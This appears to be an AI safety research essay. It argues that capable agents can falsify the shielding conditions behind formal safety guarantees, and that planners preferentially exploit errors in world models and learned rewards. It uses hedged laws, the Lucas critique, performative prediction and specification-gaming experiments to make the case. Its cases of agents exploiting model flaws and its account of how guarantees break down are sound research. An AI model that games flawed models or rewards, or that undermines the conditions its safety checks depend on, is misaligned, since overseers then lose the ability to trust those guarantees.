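# Capable AI agents as disturbing factors that break the conditions safety guarantees rely on

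## Hedged laws, shielding conditions and guarantees relative to a model

In AI safety research, a guarantee is a proof that an AI system will stay within stated limits, or a proven bound on the probability that it will stray outside them. Engineers already prove results of this kind about aircraft controllers and some software, and several research programs hope to do the same for much more capable AI systems. The proof is about a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and it applies to the real system only while that description is accurate. Practical descriptions are accurate only under some conditions. A capable agent, meaning an AI system that is good at finding ways to act on its surroundings to reach a goal, may itself bring about the conditions in which the description fails. Philosophers of science have long studied the simpler half of this problem through laws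 that hold only while nothing interferes.

### Laws that hold while nothing interferes

In *Ceteris paribus laws need machines to generate them*, the philosophers Pemberton and Cartwright (2014) accept the law that aspirin cures headaches, but with the unstated condition that someone with a headache and the right physiology swallows the tablet. Philosophers call such a generalization a ceteris paribus law, from the Latin for "other things being equal", or more plainly a hedged law. A factor outside the law's stated scope that makes it fail is an interferer. Physics has hedged laws too. Under Kepler's first law, each planet moves in an elliptical orbit with the sun at one focus. As Cartwright (1999) explains in *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, Newton's theory yields that ellipse for a sun and one planet with no other massive body around. A second planet's pull distorts the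 path. Astronomers found Neptune because its pull, which was missing from their calculations, made Uranus stray from its predicted orbit.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) distinguishes two conditions that the Latin phrase covers. On the comparative reading, other factors must stay constant. For example, a gas expands when heated, provided that its pressure and the other factors don't change. On the exclusive reading, interferers must be absent. Kepler's law that planets move in ellipses needs the exclusive reading, because even a constant pull from another body would distort the ellipse. From here on, "hedged law" has the exclusive sense. Scientists can sometimes list every interferer that a hedge rules out. Nobody can complete the list for "birds can fly", so its hedge has to exclude anything that might interfere, known or unknown. Some philosophers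 object that such an open-ended hedge leaves a law either false or trivially true, and the dispute continues.

A planet's elliptical orbit results from two masses and the attraction between them, and anything else that pushes or pulls on either mass will change it. Such influences are common, so a stable regularity usually depends on an arrangement that keeps them out, which Cartwright calls a shielding condition. In the solar system, the shielding comes mostly from distance and the sun's enormous mass. A toaster's casing helps protect its mechanism, but a hammer blow can still stop it working. In an *Introduction* to a later debate about these ideas, Cartwright adds that microchip designers screen out every influence they cannot represent in their theory, and that imperfect shielding gives "shaky regularities".

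Someone who discovers a disturbance can either add it to the model or keep the model simple and state that the disturbance must be absent. For Kepler's law, Pemberton and Cartwright suggest adding the other planets and perhaps certain comets, which makes the predictions more accurate but the model much more complicated. People who prove properties of machines face the same choice for every factor they can think of. Their proofs implicitly assume that any factor they overlook is absent.

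### World model, specification and verifier

The fullest recent statement of what a guarantee for an advanced AI system would involve comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They want developers of dangerous systems to meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Testing alone cannot get there, they argue, because testers may look hard for a failure and miss it. They propose instead a family of approaches with three components:

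- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a specification, which states precisely which behavior or outcomes are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces evidence, open to checking by others, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the car's other components, other road users and how they behave, the shape of the road and the weather. The specification might be a set of driving rules, with some taking priority over others. The world model allows the specification to be about outcomes. Without it, a verifier can establish that certain camera images lead to certain steering commands, but not whether those commands lead to a collision.

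Their Definition 3.1 sets three criteria for a guaranteed safe AI system. The specification has to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier has to supply a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof, a bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation grows. The world model should cover "all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment" that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of allowing too many possible effects.

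The guarantee depends heavily on that last criterion. The model must include everything that makes a difference to the specification, though it may leave out the rest. But an effect can be relevant without anyone having thought of it, and leaving it out of the model does not prevent a proof. In the philosophers' terms, the criterion is an open-ended hedge, because it requires that no interferer, known or unknown, lie outside the model.

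An appendix to the same work puts the definition in symbols. Let *S* be the set of states of the world, *A* the set of actions and *O* the set of observations. The system acts according to a policy π, which maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model *m* maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nothing bad happens. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result lies in some permissible range.

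This scheme represents the actual world only through *m*. Whoever builds *m* must decide what counts as a state and what counts as an action before verification begins. If the real system can affect its surroundings in a way that no element of *A* represents, the value of ψ(π, *m*) does not change.

### The "if" in the guarantee

A guarantee of this kind is therefore a conditional statement that the system is safe if the model's assumptions hold. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and hardware. The survey *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes it as offering a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". That certainty applies to the whole conditional statement, and whether the assumptions are true in the world has to be established by other means.

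In 1960 the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System mistook a moonrise for a massive missile attack. Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) asks whether a proof that the system was correct would have prevented the mistake, and Ladkin's *Limiting Program Verification* takes up the same example. Nobody had produced such a proof, but it would have related the program to somebody's description of the sky. If that description had left out the moon, a program that reported missiles whenever the radar returned a large echo might have been proved correct.

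Dalrymple and colleagues openly warn that a world model's assumptions "may hold only part of the time", so they want the model to include a record of its domain of validity, the situations in which its predictions are accurate enough for their use. People disagree about whether anyone can build good enough models of open-ended settings. The general reply to doubters from Dalrymple and colleagues is that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least lets others inspect those beliefs. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers testing, which has hidden assumptions of its own, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a particular assumption is true.

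They also show how to discount a proof for possible errors in the model. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably meets the specification in the model should then meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a proof covering a thousand steps, this gives about 90% confidence if ε is one in ten thousand, but only about 37% if ε is one in a thousand. ε is also an estimate about the world, and it has to hold along the path that the system actually takes. An error rate measured in ordinary situations is weak evidence of the error rate on a path that leads outside them.

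### Models that leave room for error

Another way to cope with an imperfect model is to weaken its claims. Suppose a model of some equipment includes only one claim about temperature, that it stays below 50 degrees. If the temperature turns out to be 32, this model is still right, whereas one that predicted exactly 31 would be wrong. The weaker model is also enough to verify a specification that requires only that the temperature never reach 60.

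Computer scientists call a model like this a sound overapproximation because it allows every behavior that the real system can show, and possibly more. For a state *s* and an action *a*, let *R*(*s*, *a*) be the set of states that could really come next, and *M*(*s*, *a*) the set that the model allows. The model is sound if *R*(*s*, *a*) is contained in *M*(*s*, *a*) for every state and action that can arise. If the real system starts in a state that the model allows as a start, then every state it reaches is also one that the model allows, for as long as the containment holds. So if a verifier proves that no sequence of states in the model reaches an unsafe state, the real system will not reach one either.

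Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way. No one can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, so the model specifies a set of possible behaviors for each person, and the verifier has to check the system against all of them.

However, safe systems may fail the test. The model that only bounds the temperature below 50 can't be used to prove that it stays below 40, even if the real temperature never passes 35. A modeler can always make a model sound by allowing more behavior, but a model that permits any temperature is true of every machine and supports no useful proof about any of them.

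Even a vague law needs the hedge that nothing interferes. A fire in the building or a jammed cooling fan would break "The temperature stays below 50". In the notation above, the proof assumes that *R* is contained in *M*, which is a claim about the real world. Overapproximation makes the domain of validity larger, often much larger, but still limited.

The most ambitious world models that Dalrymple and colleagues consider would be sound abstractions of the laws of physics. Even for these, they say the specification must require the system to stay within the domains where physicists know their theories are accurate. This makes the shielding condition part of what must be proved. The argument is not circular, because the model is accurate while the system is inside the domain, and if the model always predicts that the next step is also inside, the system never leaves. But the people who write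 the specification must be able to define the boundary in the model's own vocabulary, which is a demanding requirement for models less fundamental than physics. The early-warning system's designers, for example, could not have drawn a boundary around "skies without a moon" unless they had thought of the moon.

### When the system can reach its own assumptions

The role of such assumptions is unusually clear in a theorem from *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026). The paper considers an AI agent that makes bookings and payments for someone else. Before each action, the agent must submit a proof that the action respects an agreed set of clauses, such as a budget of 2,000 euros or a ban on sending a passport to anyone but the consulate. A separate program checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof passes. The theorem establishes that, under six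 numbered assumptions, the world stays safe at every instant from the contract's start to its close, whatever the agent requests.

Two of the six connect the program's records to the outside world. Fidelity requires that the records remain true as events unfold, and adequacy requires that any world that fits a set of compliant records is safe. Fidelity can depend on small differences in what a record means. If a hotel confirms a booking on Tuesday and cancels it on Wednesday, a record that the hotel confirmed it on Tuesday remains true, but a record that the booking is currently confirmed does not, unless the model has allowed for cancellations.

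The threats to the assumptions so far come from hotels. Ciliberto and colleagues then suppose that the agent has its own access to, for example, a mailbox, and can delete messages while an approved tool is reading them. What can happen during a tool call now depends on which agent is present. If the model is enlarged to cover everything any agent might do, and that includes a breach of contract during every call, the checker can never approve anything. The agent might also change the world without changing the records, making them false, and enlarging the model of the tools would not by itself correct them. Ciliberto and colleagues' usual remedy is to cut off the agent's access to the world except through the approved tools, which adds a seventh assumption.

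Safety claims also depend on such conditions when the AI does not misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver. That record supports an estimate of the failure rate only while traffic stays the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. More generally, Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and they advise developers to assume that conditions will shift.

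An engineer who relies on a conditional guarantee normally treats the condition as a fact about the surroundings, to be checked before the machine starts and perhaps again at intervals. This makes sense for a toaster, which can't seek out ways to break the condition, but it may not be enough when the system being verified can make the condition false.

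## When an agent counts as an interferer

Suppose a thermostat controls a 3-kilowatt heater in a small house. With the windows shut, the house loses 0.1 kilowatts for each degree it is warmer than the outside air, so the heater can keep it up to 30 degrees warmer than outdoors. When it is 0 degrees outside, the heater can easily hold the house at 20. If somebody opens enough windows to double the rate of heat loss, the heater can hold it at only 15. "The thermostat keeps the house at 20 degrees" is therefore a hedged law, and closed windows are one of its shielding conditions.

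A household robot that can open windows may or may not threaten a proof about the temperature, depending on the model behind the proof. If the model treats the rate of heat loss as a constant, the robot can falsify the conclusion by an act that the model has no way to represent. This suggests a definition. An agent is an interferer with a regularity, relative to a model, if two things are true:

- some course of action open to the agent would make one of the regularity's shielding conditions false;
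- the model does not represent how that condition depends on the agent's actions.

An action is open to an agent if the agent is able to take it, whether or not it ever will. The robot might open the windows to let out cooking smells without knowing anything about the thermostat, and the modeler may not know that this would interfere with it. Strevens (2012), in *"Ceteris Paribus" Hedges*, argues that a hedge like "other things being equal" refers to whatever mechanism the scientists have in mind, and so excludes everything that would stop that mechanism, including things the scientists could not list or even recognize. Similarly, an agent can be an interferer because it is able to break a condition that nobody has written down.

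### Turning an interferer into a variable

The second half of the definition makes being an interferer relative to a model. If the modeler adds a variable for the windows and lets the robot's actions set it, opening them becomes an ordinary input. The enlarged model correctly predicts 15 degrees, and a verifier that uses it will detect that the house can get too cold. The robot is then no longer an interferer with respect to the windows. But the enlarged model has its own shielding conditions, which the robot might break by, for example, pulling the insulation out of the loft.

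Sometimes a problem can be solved only by enlarging the model. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylized example about Covid-19. Policy makers impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. Every forecast is then wrong, because one above one half leads to distancing and few cases, while one of one half or less leads to no distancing and certainly many cases. A forecaster who predicts many cases without distancing and few cases with it will be right whatever the policy makers do. The forecast still influences the epidemic, but the model now includes the policy makers' response as a variable.

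### Disturbances, inputs and interventions

A gust of wind that blows a window open also breaks a shielding condition. However, the frequency of gusts doesn't depend on the robot's policy, so an engineer can estimate it from weather records and include it in a bound on the probability of failure. How often the robot opens windows depends on what it is trying to do, so an estimate made under one set of instructions may be useless under another. Turning the thermostat's dial from 20 to 21, by contrast, only changes an input within the range that the model covers.

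Interference is easy to confuse with intervention, a related notion in the philosophy of causation. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, defines an intervention on a variable *X* as a change to *X* that can affect another variable *Y* only through *X* and is not correlated with *Y*'s other causes. For example, heating a gas in a rigid container is an intervention on its temperature. The pressure rises as the gas law predicts, so the relation between temperature and pressure still holds. Woodward calls a relation invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on its variables. Its domain of invariance is the range of changes under which it would hold.

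Some relations do not hold under any intervention. A barometer's reading falls before storms because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Woodward imagines somebody who moves the dial at random and fixes it in place with a nail. The readings then no longer correlate with storms. Even if a model built from years of barometer records were very accurate, an agent able to reach the dial would still be an interferer relative to it. An intervention is therefore also an interference if it takes a relation outside its domain of invariance, whereas an intervention inside that domain only changes an input.

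Machine learning researchers use the term distribution shift for any change in the kind of data a system receives, whatever the cause. Either a record cold winter or the robot might take the house outside the conditions its model covers, and a program that monitors only the indoor temperature may be unable to tell which one did. The remedy depends on the cause, because restricting the robot would not help if the problem was the cold.

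### Three routes

An agent can break a regularity by pushing a variable out of range, dismantling a shield, or changing how other people behave.

Woodward uses a spring to illustrate the two physical ways of breaking a law's conditions. Over some range of extensions, the spring obeys Hooke's law, which says that the restoring force is proportional to the extension. Stretching the spring too far pushes the extension out of that range. Heating it to a high temperature or cutting it with shears removes a background condition that the law doesn't mention. Woodward adds that even a small extension can break the law if the way of producing it deforms the spring. A list of permitted ranges is therefore not enough to specify a domain of validity, because an agent could keep every listed variable within its range and still break the relation by the way it produced those values. More fundamental laws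 are less vulnerable to this. Within the classical domain, whether Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism hold depends on the values of their variables, not on how anyone produced them.

The economist Trygve Haavelmo made a similar comparison in 1944, in a passage that Woodward quotes. Speed tests on a flat, dry road could establish an accurate relation between the pressure on a car's throttle and its top speed. The relation would be good enough for driving on that road, but it would have little "autonomy", because it depends on many other relations, some of them temporary. The laws of thermodynamics have much more autonomy, since they hold whatever happens to the rest of the car. Woodward treats autonomy as another name for invariance and gives examples of what would disrupt the throttle relation. Stamping on the pedal hard enough to destroy it pushes a variable out of range, while driving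 up a hill, changing the fuel mixture or adjusting the carburetor removes one of the conditions of the tests. People other than the driver play little part in this example, although the car's owner might respond to the driving by fitting a speed limiter.

Other people matter more in the house. If the robot makes the kitchen stuffy, the residents may open the windows. Even the thermostat can have this effect. Its only actions are to switch the heater on and off, and the model represents both, but if somebody has set it too high, the residents will get hot and open the windows. An agent therefore doesn't need to be intelligent to be an interferer, but a more capable agent can take more actions and set off longer causal chains.

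Dalrymple and colleagues raise the possibility that human drivers could grow more aggressive around self-driving cars. This would be a pure case of changed behavior, since the cars damage nothing and only give way, as their designers intended. No single instance of giving way makes a difference, but after thousands of cars have done it for months, drivers may learn that cutting in front of them is safe. The definition of an interferer therefore has to cover courses of action, and sometimes the conduct of a whole fleet. A verifier that checks each maneuver against a fixed model of human drivers could approve every cautious maneuver and miss that together they change how people drive, which makes the model out of date.

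### The Lucas critique

Economists argued about this problem in the 1970s. Forecasters then modeled the economy with equations whose parameters they estimated from past data. To compare policies, they put different values for taxes or the money supply into the same equations. In his 1976 essay *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas objected that the parameters reflect the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what people expect the government to do. A change of policy therefore changes the parameters, and the old equations cannot predict its effects.

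Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be lower, and output higher, when inflation is higher. The large models of the time implied that a government could have permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's alternative model, a seller who sees the price of a product rise cannot tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising together. The seller guesses that it is partly the first and produces more. A general rise in prices that everyone expected has no such effect. If the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend, then

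output gap = *b* × (inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose *b* is 0.5 and inflation has varied unpredictably around 2% for years, so people expect 2%. Output is 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation and 1% below it in years with none. An economist who fits a line to these years will find that the output gap equals 0.5 × inflation − 1, and the fit may be excellent. According to this line, a steady 6% inflation would keep output 2% above trend. It will in the first year if the increase surprises people, because 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2. Once people expect 6%, the gap is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0. The −1 in the fitted line was −0.5 times the expected inflation of 2%, so it becomes −3 when people expect 6%.

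The slope can change too. In Lucas's model, *b* is proportional to *r*/(*r* + *v*), where *r* is the variance of relative prices between markets and *v* is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If *v* starts equal to *r* and an erratic policy triples it, the fraction falls from a half to a quarter, because sellers learn to respond less to a rise in their own price.

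The government in this example is an interferer relative to the fitted line. The line holds only while people expect 2% inflation, and the policy changes their expectations, which the line does not include as a variable. Lucas accepted that the forecasting models of the time predicted well over short periods, but thought this success was no evidence about the effects of a new policy. The same caution applies to a world model whose predictions were accurate before a capable agent started to act.

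How much the dependence matters in a particular case is an empirical question. Keynesian economists disputed how far it explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Lucas calculated that the dependence could matter a lot for a tax credit on investment. A standard method assumed that firms would expect the credit to be permanent. If they instead expected it to last about a year and return every five years or so, its effect on investment would be about 4.5 times as large, though Lucas thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce this figure somewhat.

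Lucas's remedy was to write the parameters of people's behavior as a function of the government's policy rule, and then estimate that function. This can work for rules that the government announces and people understand. But Lucas thought no conceivable model could forecast the response to a series of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to model how people will react to an AI agent whose policy they don't know.

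### Performative prediction

Machine learning has its own version of the problem. Someone who trains a predictive model usually assumes that the data come from a fixed probability distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, let the distribution depend on the model in use. If θ stands for the model's parameters, then D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying it. The quantity to minimize is the performative risk,

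PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ measures the error on a data point *Z* and E is the average. The predictive model plays the part of the agent here, and D is the model of how the world responds to it.

The main example in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) is a bank's lending model, which can affect its own data in more than one way. If the model rates an applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper suggests that the bank could deal with this by predicting default for each possible interest rate, which again turns an interferer into a variable. Customers who change their payment patterns because they know about the model are harder to deal with, according to the paper, because they undermine the correlations that the model learned.

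Perdomo and colleagues also give an example with a biased coin, worked through here with one choice of numbers. Let *X* be a feature equal to 1 or −1, and let a model predict heads with probability 0.5 + θ*X*. The true probability is 0.5 + 0.2*X* + 0.2θ*X*, so the prediction changes the chance of heads. With no influence from a model, the best fit is θ = 0.2. Deploying that model changes the true coefficient of *X* to 0.24. Retraining on the new data gives θ = 0.24, which changes the coefficient to 0.248, and further rounds converge on 0.25, where predictions match the true probabilities. But the average squared error is lowest at θ = 1/3. When *X* is 1, this model predicts heads with probability 0.83, although the true probability is only 0.77. Its predictions are further from the true probabilities, but they make the coin more biased, so its flips are easier to predict.

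Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call these two ways of reducing error "learning" and "steering." The coin example goes beyond Lucas's problem because it involves steering. Lucas's government makes the fitted line inaccurate as a side effect of its policy, whereas a process that selects θ for low performative risk favors models that change the world in ways that reduce their own error. Experiments have also shown optimizers exploiting errors in their models.

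Accurate prediction is sometimes possible even when a model influences its data. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would necessarily invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that at least one forecast will come true after publication if the outcome is a continuous function of the forecast. The Covid example does not meet this condition because the policy makers' response jumps at one half.

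More recently, Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the model's influence is small enough and the error function is suitably curved. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers the influence in real settings too large to treat as a small correction, and extends the result to strong influence. In the simplest case, the average outcome is a stable part, such as the quality of a video, plus β times the prediction. If β is 3, each round of plain retraining triples the distance from the fixed point. With a penalty of strength δ on large predictions, each round multiplies the distance by β/(1 + δ) instead, so a penalty of 5 halves it. This is useful for a video platform, which can deploy and correct its model many times, but less useful for a guarantee against catastrophe, which has to hold the first time.

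When Perdomo and colleagues replace a fixed distribution with D(θ), they add the assumption that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution. Drivers who learn over several years would violate this, because their behavior depends on the fleet's history as well as its current software. Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, regard some error in the map D as inevitable and propose choosing a model that performs well even if the true map differs from the assumed one. Like a sound overapproximation, this protects against errors of a kind and size that the modeler has allowed for.

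Feedback of this kind is one reason to follow Dalrymple and colleagues in assuming that powerful AI will cause distribution shift. Having a world model does not automatically protect against this shift. The equations that Lucas criticized were world models too, and they failed because they left out the effect of policy on behavior. Requiring a world model to cover all the relevant effects of the AI system means, in the terms used here, requiring that the system not be an interferer with anything the specification depends on. The requirement is right, but meeting it takes a model of how people will respond to the system.

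### Two objections

An agent is an interferer only if a shielding condition becomes false. This keeps the definition from being trivial, because every action disturbs something, but most disturbances leave most regularities intact. Woodward points out that the law of gravitation holds regardless of the color of the masses or what happens to the stock market. Similarly, a robot that crosses a room moves the air and warms it slightly, but the thermostat still works, and a model that bounds the temperature instead of predicting it exactly can allow for the added warmth.

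The objection is still partly correct. An agent with many available actions will almost certainly be an interferer with some regularity, relative to any model of practical size, so saying only that is uninformative. The useful claim is that the agent interferes with a particular regularity that a proof relies on, and that claim may well be false. For example, a robot may pose no threat to the proof about the temperature if it cannot reach the windows, the heater or the sensor, or influence anyone who can.

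An agent is part of nature, so the laws of nature already cover whatever it does, but it can still break more local regularities. Cutting a spring violates no law of physics, yet Hooke's law stops holding for that spring because it described the intact object. Similarly, Lucas's government changes a relationship plotted on a chart without violating any deeper truth about how people make decisions. Proofs about practical systems usually rely on local regularities like these, because a proof from basic physics would be far too complicated.

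The objection does show where interference would stop. Relative to a model that consisted only of fundamental laws and represented every physical action of the agent, the agent could interfere only by reaching conditions in which those laws fail, which few agents could do. However, the model would also have to represent the agent's own workings and the people around it in enough detail to determine what they will do. If it instead allowed everything that physics permits them to do, it would be sound, but it would allow the robot to open the windows, so no one could use it to prove that the house stays warm.

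## Why search for good plans finds the model's errors

A household robot that is able to open the windows may never do so. If it picked its actions without regard to any prediction, it would break a shielding condition only as often as chance allowed, and an engineer could treat the breaches like gusts of wind. But agents that plan use a model to predict how well each course of action would turn out, and then choose one with a high predicted score. The worry that this way of choosing favors the model's mistakes rests on three premises:

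1. The model is wrong about some of the plans that the agent could carry out.
2. Some of these errors make a plan look better than it is.
3. The harder an agent searches, the more reliably it finds the plan that looks best.

If all three are true, an agent that searches harder will tend to choose plans that look good because of an error. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle. Its model then predicts a clear path through the obstacle's location, and its planner may select that path. For now, we assume that the agent plans with the same model that the verifier uses for its proof.

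### Errors that raise a plan's score

The first premise is hard to dispute for any model of practical size. The second is less obvious, because most errors bring an agent no reward. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) partly supports this objection. It examines three families of models that predict the frames of Atari games. It pairs each imagined run with a real run that follows the same actions, then swaps real frames into the imagined run to find which steps make the predicted total score wrong. Those steps are concentrated where the game awards points or ends, so a model can presumably draw much of the background wrongly without affecting a planner.

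However, a planner is more likely to choose a plan if the model's errors raise its score, and less likely to if they lower it. The errors can therefore average out to zero over all plans and still make the plan the agent picks look much better than it is.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a model must rank some worse policy above a better one, unless it ranks all policies equal or ranks them exactly as they rank in the real world. A model therefore can't miss only some of the differences between policies without also getting a pair backward. The proof assumes that the world has finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can choose from a rich enough set of policies, roughly one that includes every small variation on some policy. The set of all policies close to the best one qualifies, so discarding the bad policies doesn't help.

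The theorem says only that a reversal exists, and it may be too small to matter. A second result in the same paper bounds its size. Let each step bring a reward between 0 and 1, let the model's probability for any set of next states be off by at most δ, and let *H* be the number of steps that the planner effectively looks ahead. Rearranging the paper's formula, the model and the world cannot both prefer opposite policies by more than

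*H*(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1 + 1/δ).

With δ = 0.001, a planner that looks 33 steps ahead cannot suffer a reversal much larger than 1, the reward for one perfect step. At 1,000 steps the bound is about 500, half of the largest possible total. The bound is tight, so some models permit reversals of that size. While δ*H* is small, the bound grows with the square of the horizon, and *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives similar quadratic growth for a different class of models. A model that is accurate over one step may therefore be unreliable for evaluating long plans.

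### How much of the winning score is error

The third premise is true almost by definition, since adding plans to a list can't lower the highest score on it. That score reflects both the plan's real merit and error, and the proportion of each is what matters.

In the extreme case, *N* plans are equally good and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the highest score is then the one with the largest error. The expected error is zero for a plan picked at random, about 2.5 for the top plan out of 100, and about 4.9 for the top plan out of 1,000,000. Going from 100 plans to 1,000,000 only about doubles the overestimate because the largest of *N* normal errors grows roughly as √(2 ln *N*).

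Usually some plans are better than others. If their true values also vary with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the errors, then on average half of the winner's apparent lead over the typical plan is real and half is error. The winner out of 100 is truly better than average by about 1.8 and looks better by 3.5. Out of a million, those figures are 3.4 and 6.9. In this case harder search gives the agent a better plan but a less accurate prediction about it. The selection argument therefore doesn't imply that more search always leads to worse results, but a guarantee depends on the prediction being accurate.

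Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 depends on a flaw in the model, which predicts a value of 10 for it when the true value is −10. An agent that compares 100 random plans has a 1% chance of finding such a plan. An agent that compares a million will find about a hundred and will almost certainly choose one, because the best sound plan scores only about 7. The stronger search does much worse than the weaker one, although both use the same model.

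*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) gives a bound on how bad this can get. If the errors over *N* plans have a standard deviation of 1 and nothing else is known about them, the top plan's score could be too high, relative to the average error, by as much as √(*N* − 1). This happens when nearly all of the error falls on that one plan. The worst case is about 10 for 100 plans and 1,000 for a million, compared with 2.5 and 4.9 for normally distributed errors. A model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the plan that a large search will select. Some planners allow for this by discounting uncertain predictions or by not always taking the top plan.

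A verifier that approves plans before the agent chooses one does not remove the problem, because it relies on the same model. Suppose a delivery robot has 10,000 fast routes, of which only 10 are safe, and the model recognizes 99% of the unsafe ones. The verifier approves the 10 safe routes and about 100 unsafe ones, each with a proof that is valid in the model. If the robot insists on a fast route and picks an approved one at random, it has about a 91% chance of picking an unsafe one. Approval is least reliable for the fast routes, and the robot chooses among them because it prefers speed.

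### An error rate that depends on the policy

The same effect undermines the discount for model error that Dalrymple and colleagues propose, (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate ε of 0.001 per step, this formula gives about 37% confidence in a proof of n = 1,000 steps.

An engineer might estimate ε by counting the model's mistakes during ordinary use. Suppose the mistakes all occur when the robot crosses a wet floor, where the model is wrong half the time. In ordinary use the robot is on a wet floor in one step out of 500, so the engineer measures an error rate of 0.001. A planner that looks for short routes might put the robot on a wet floor in one step out of 50, because the shortest routes happen to cross wet floors and the model doesn't represent them as slippery. The error rate along the planned path is then 0.01, and the bound falls from 37% to 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%.

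The formula is still correct, but the engineer used an ε that belonged to a different policy. The lower figure is only a lower bound, since many of the model's mistakes may do no harm. More measurement of ordinary behavior would only have given a more precise estimate of 0.001. To find the relevant rate, the engineer has to measure it where the planner goes, and where it goes changes whenever its goal, its model or the amount of search changes.

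### Experiments with learned models

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early demonstration of the problem, in which an agent was trained entirely inside a learned model of a video game. Monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. One neural network learned to predict the game from recordings of random play. A much smaller one then learned to play inside those predictions. In early trials, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from shooting or put out a fireball as it formed.

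A temperature setting controls how random the model's predictions are. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures, then tested them in the real game.

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that acts at random averages 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect scores in the model had learned nothing useful. More randomness made the model's flaws harder to exploit, and the agent trained at 1.15 survived longer in the real game than in the model. At 1.30 the model was so unpredictable that the agent learned less.

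The top row is weaker evidence for the selection argument than it looks. According to *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the same work, the monsters in the model never shoot at a temperature of 0.1, whatever the agent does. Every policy then gets a high score, so the agent doesn't need to search for a flaw. The experiment also varied the model but kept the search method the same.

Bakshi and Bose varied how hard a planner searched. The planner controlled simulated robots and predicted their motion with the simulator itself, so the only errors came from the reward, which it had to learn from people's choices between pairs of clips. At each step it sampled 256 short action sequences, close to what an imitation of demonstrated behavior would do, and scored them. It then carried out the first action of their weighted average. A harder search gave more of the weight to the highest-scoring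 sequences.

On one task the robot had to open a drawer. The imitation alone opened it in all 10 runs. With a reward learned from 300 human comparisons, the gentlest search opened it in all 20 runs, but hard search failed in all 20, and its true return was 76% below that of the imitation. In a recorded run the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimeters short of the handle. The learned reward had agreed with 97% of the human judgments that Bakshi and Bose had held back to test it. A different reward model for the same task scored 88% on this kind of test, yet its scores for the planner's candidate plans correlated at only 0.07 with their true value. As in the wet floor problem, the test didn't measure accuracy on the cases the planner had to choose between.

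Search with the true reward did better than imitation on this task, so search itself did not cause the failure. Harder search against a learned reward sometimes helped too, raising the true return on a window-opening task from 295 to between 375 and 392.

Of the three components of a guarantee, these errors are closer to errors in the specification than in the world model. They are a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system is strong at planning. Bakshi and Bose also ran a version in which the planner had to learn how the robot moves. With the true reward, hard search on the drawer task still beat imitation, by 1,013 to 898. With a learned reward, harder search lowered the return from 842 to 650. In this experiment, errors about what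 people wanted did more damage than errors about physics.

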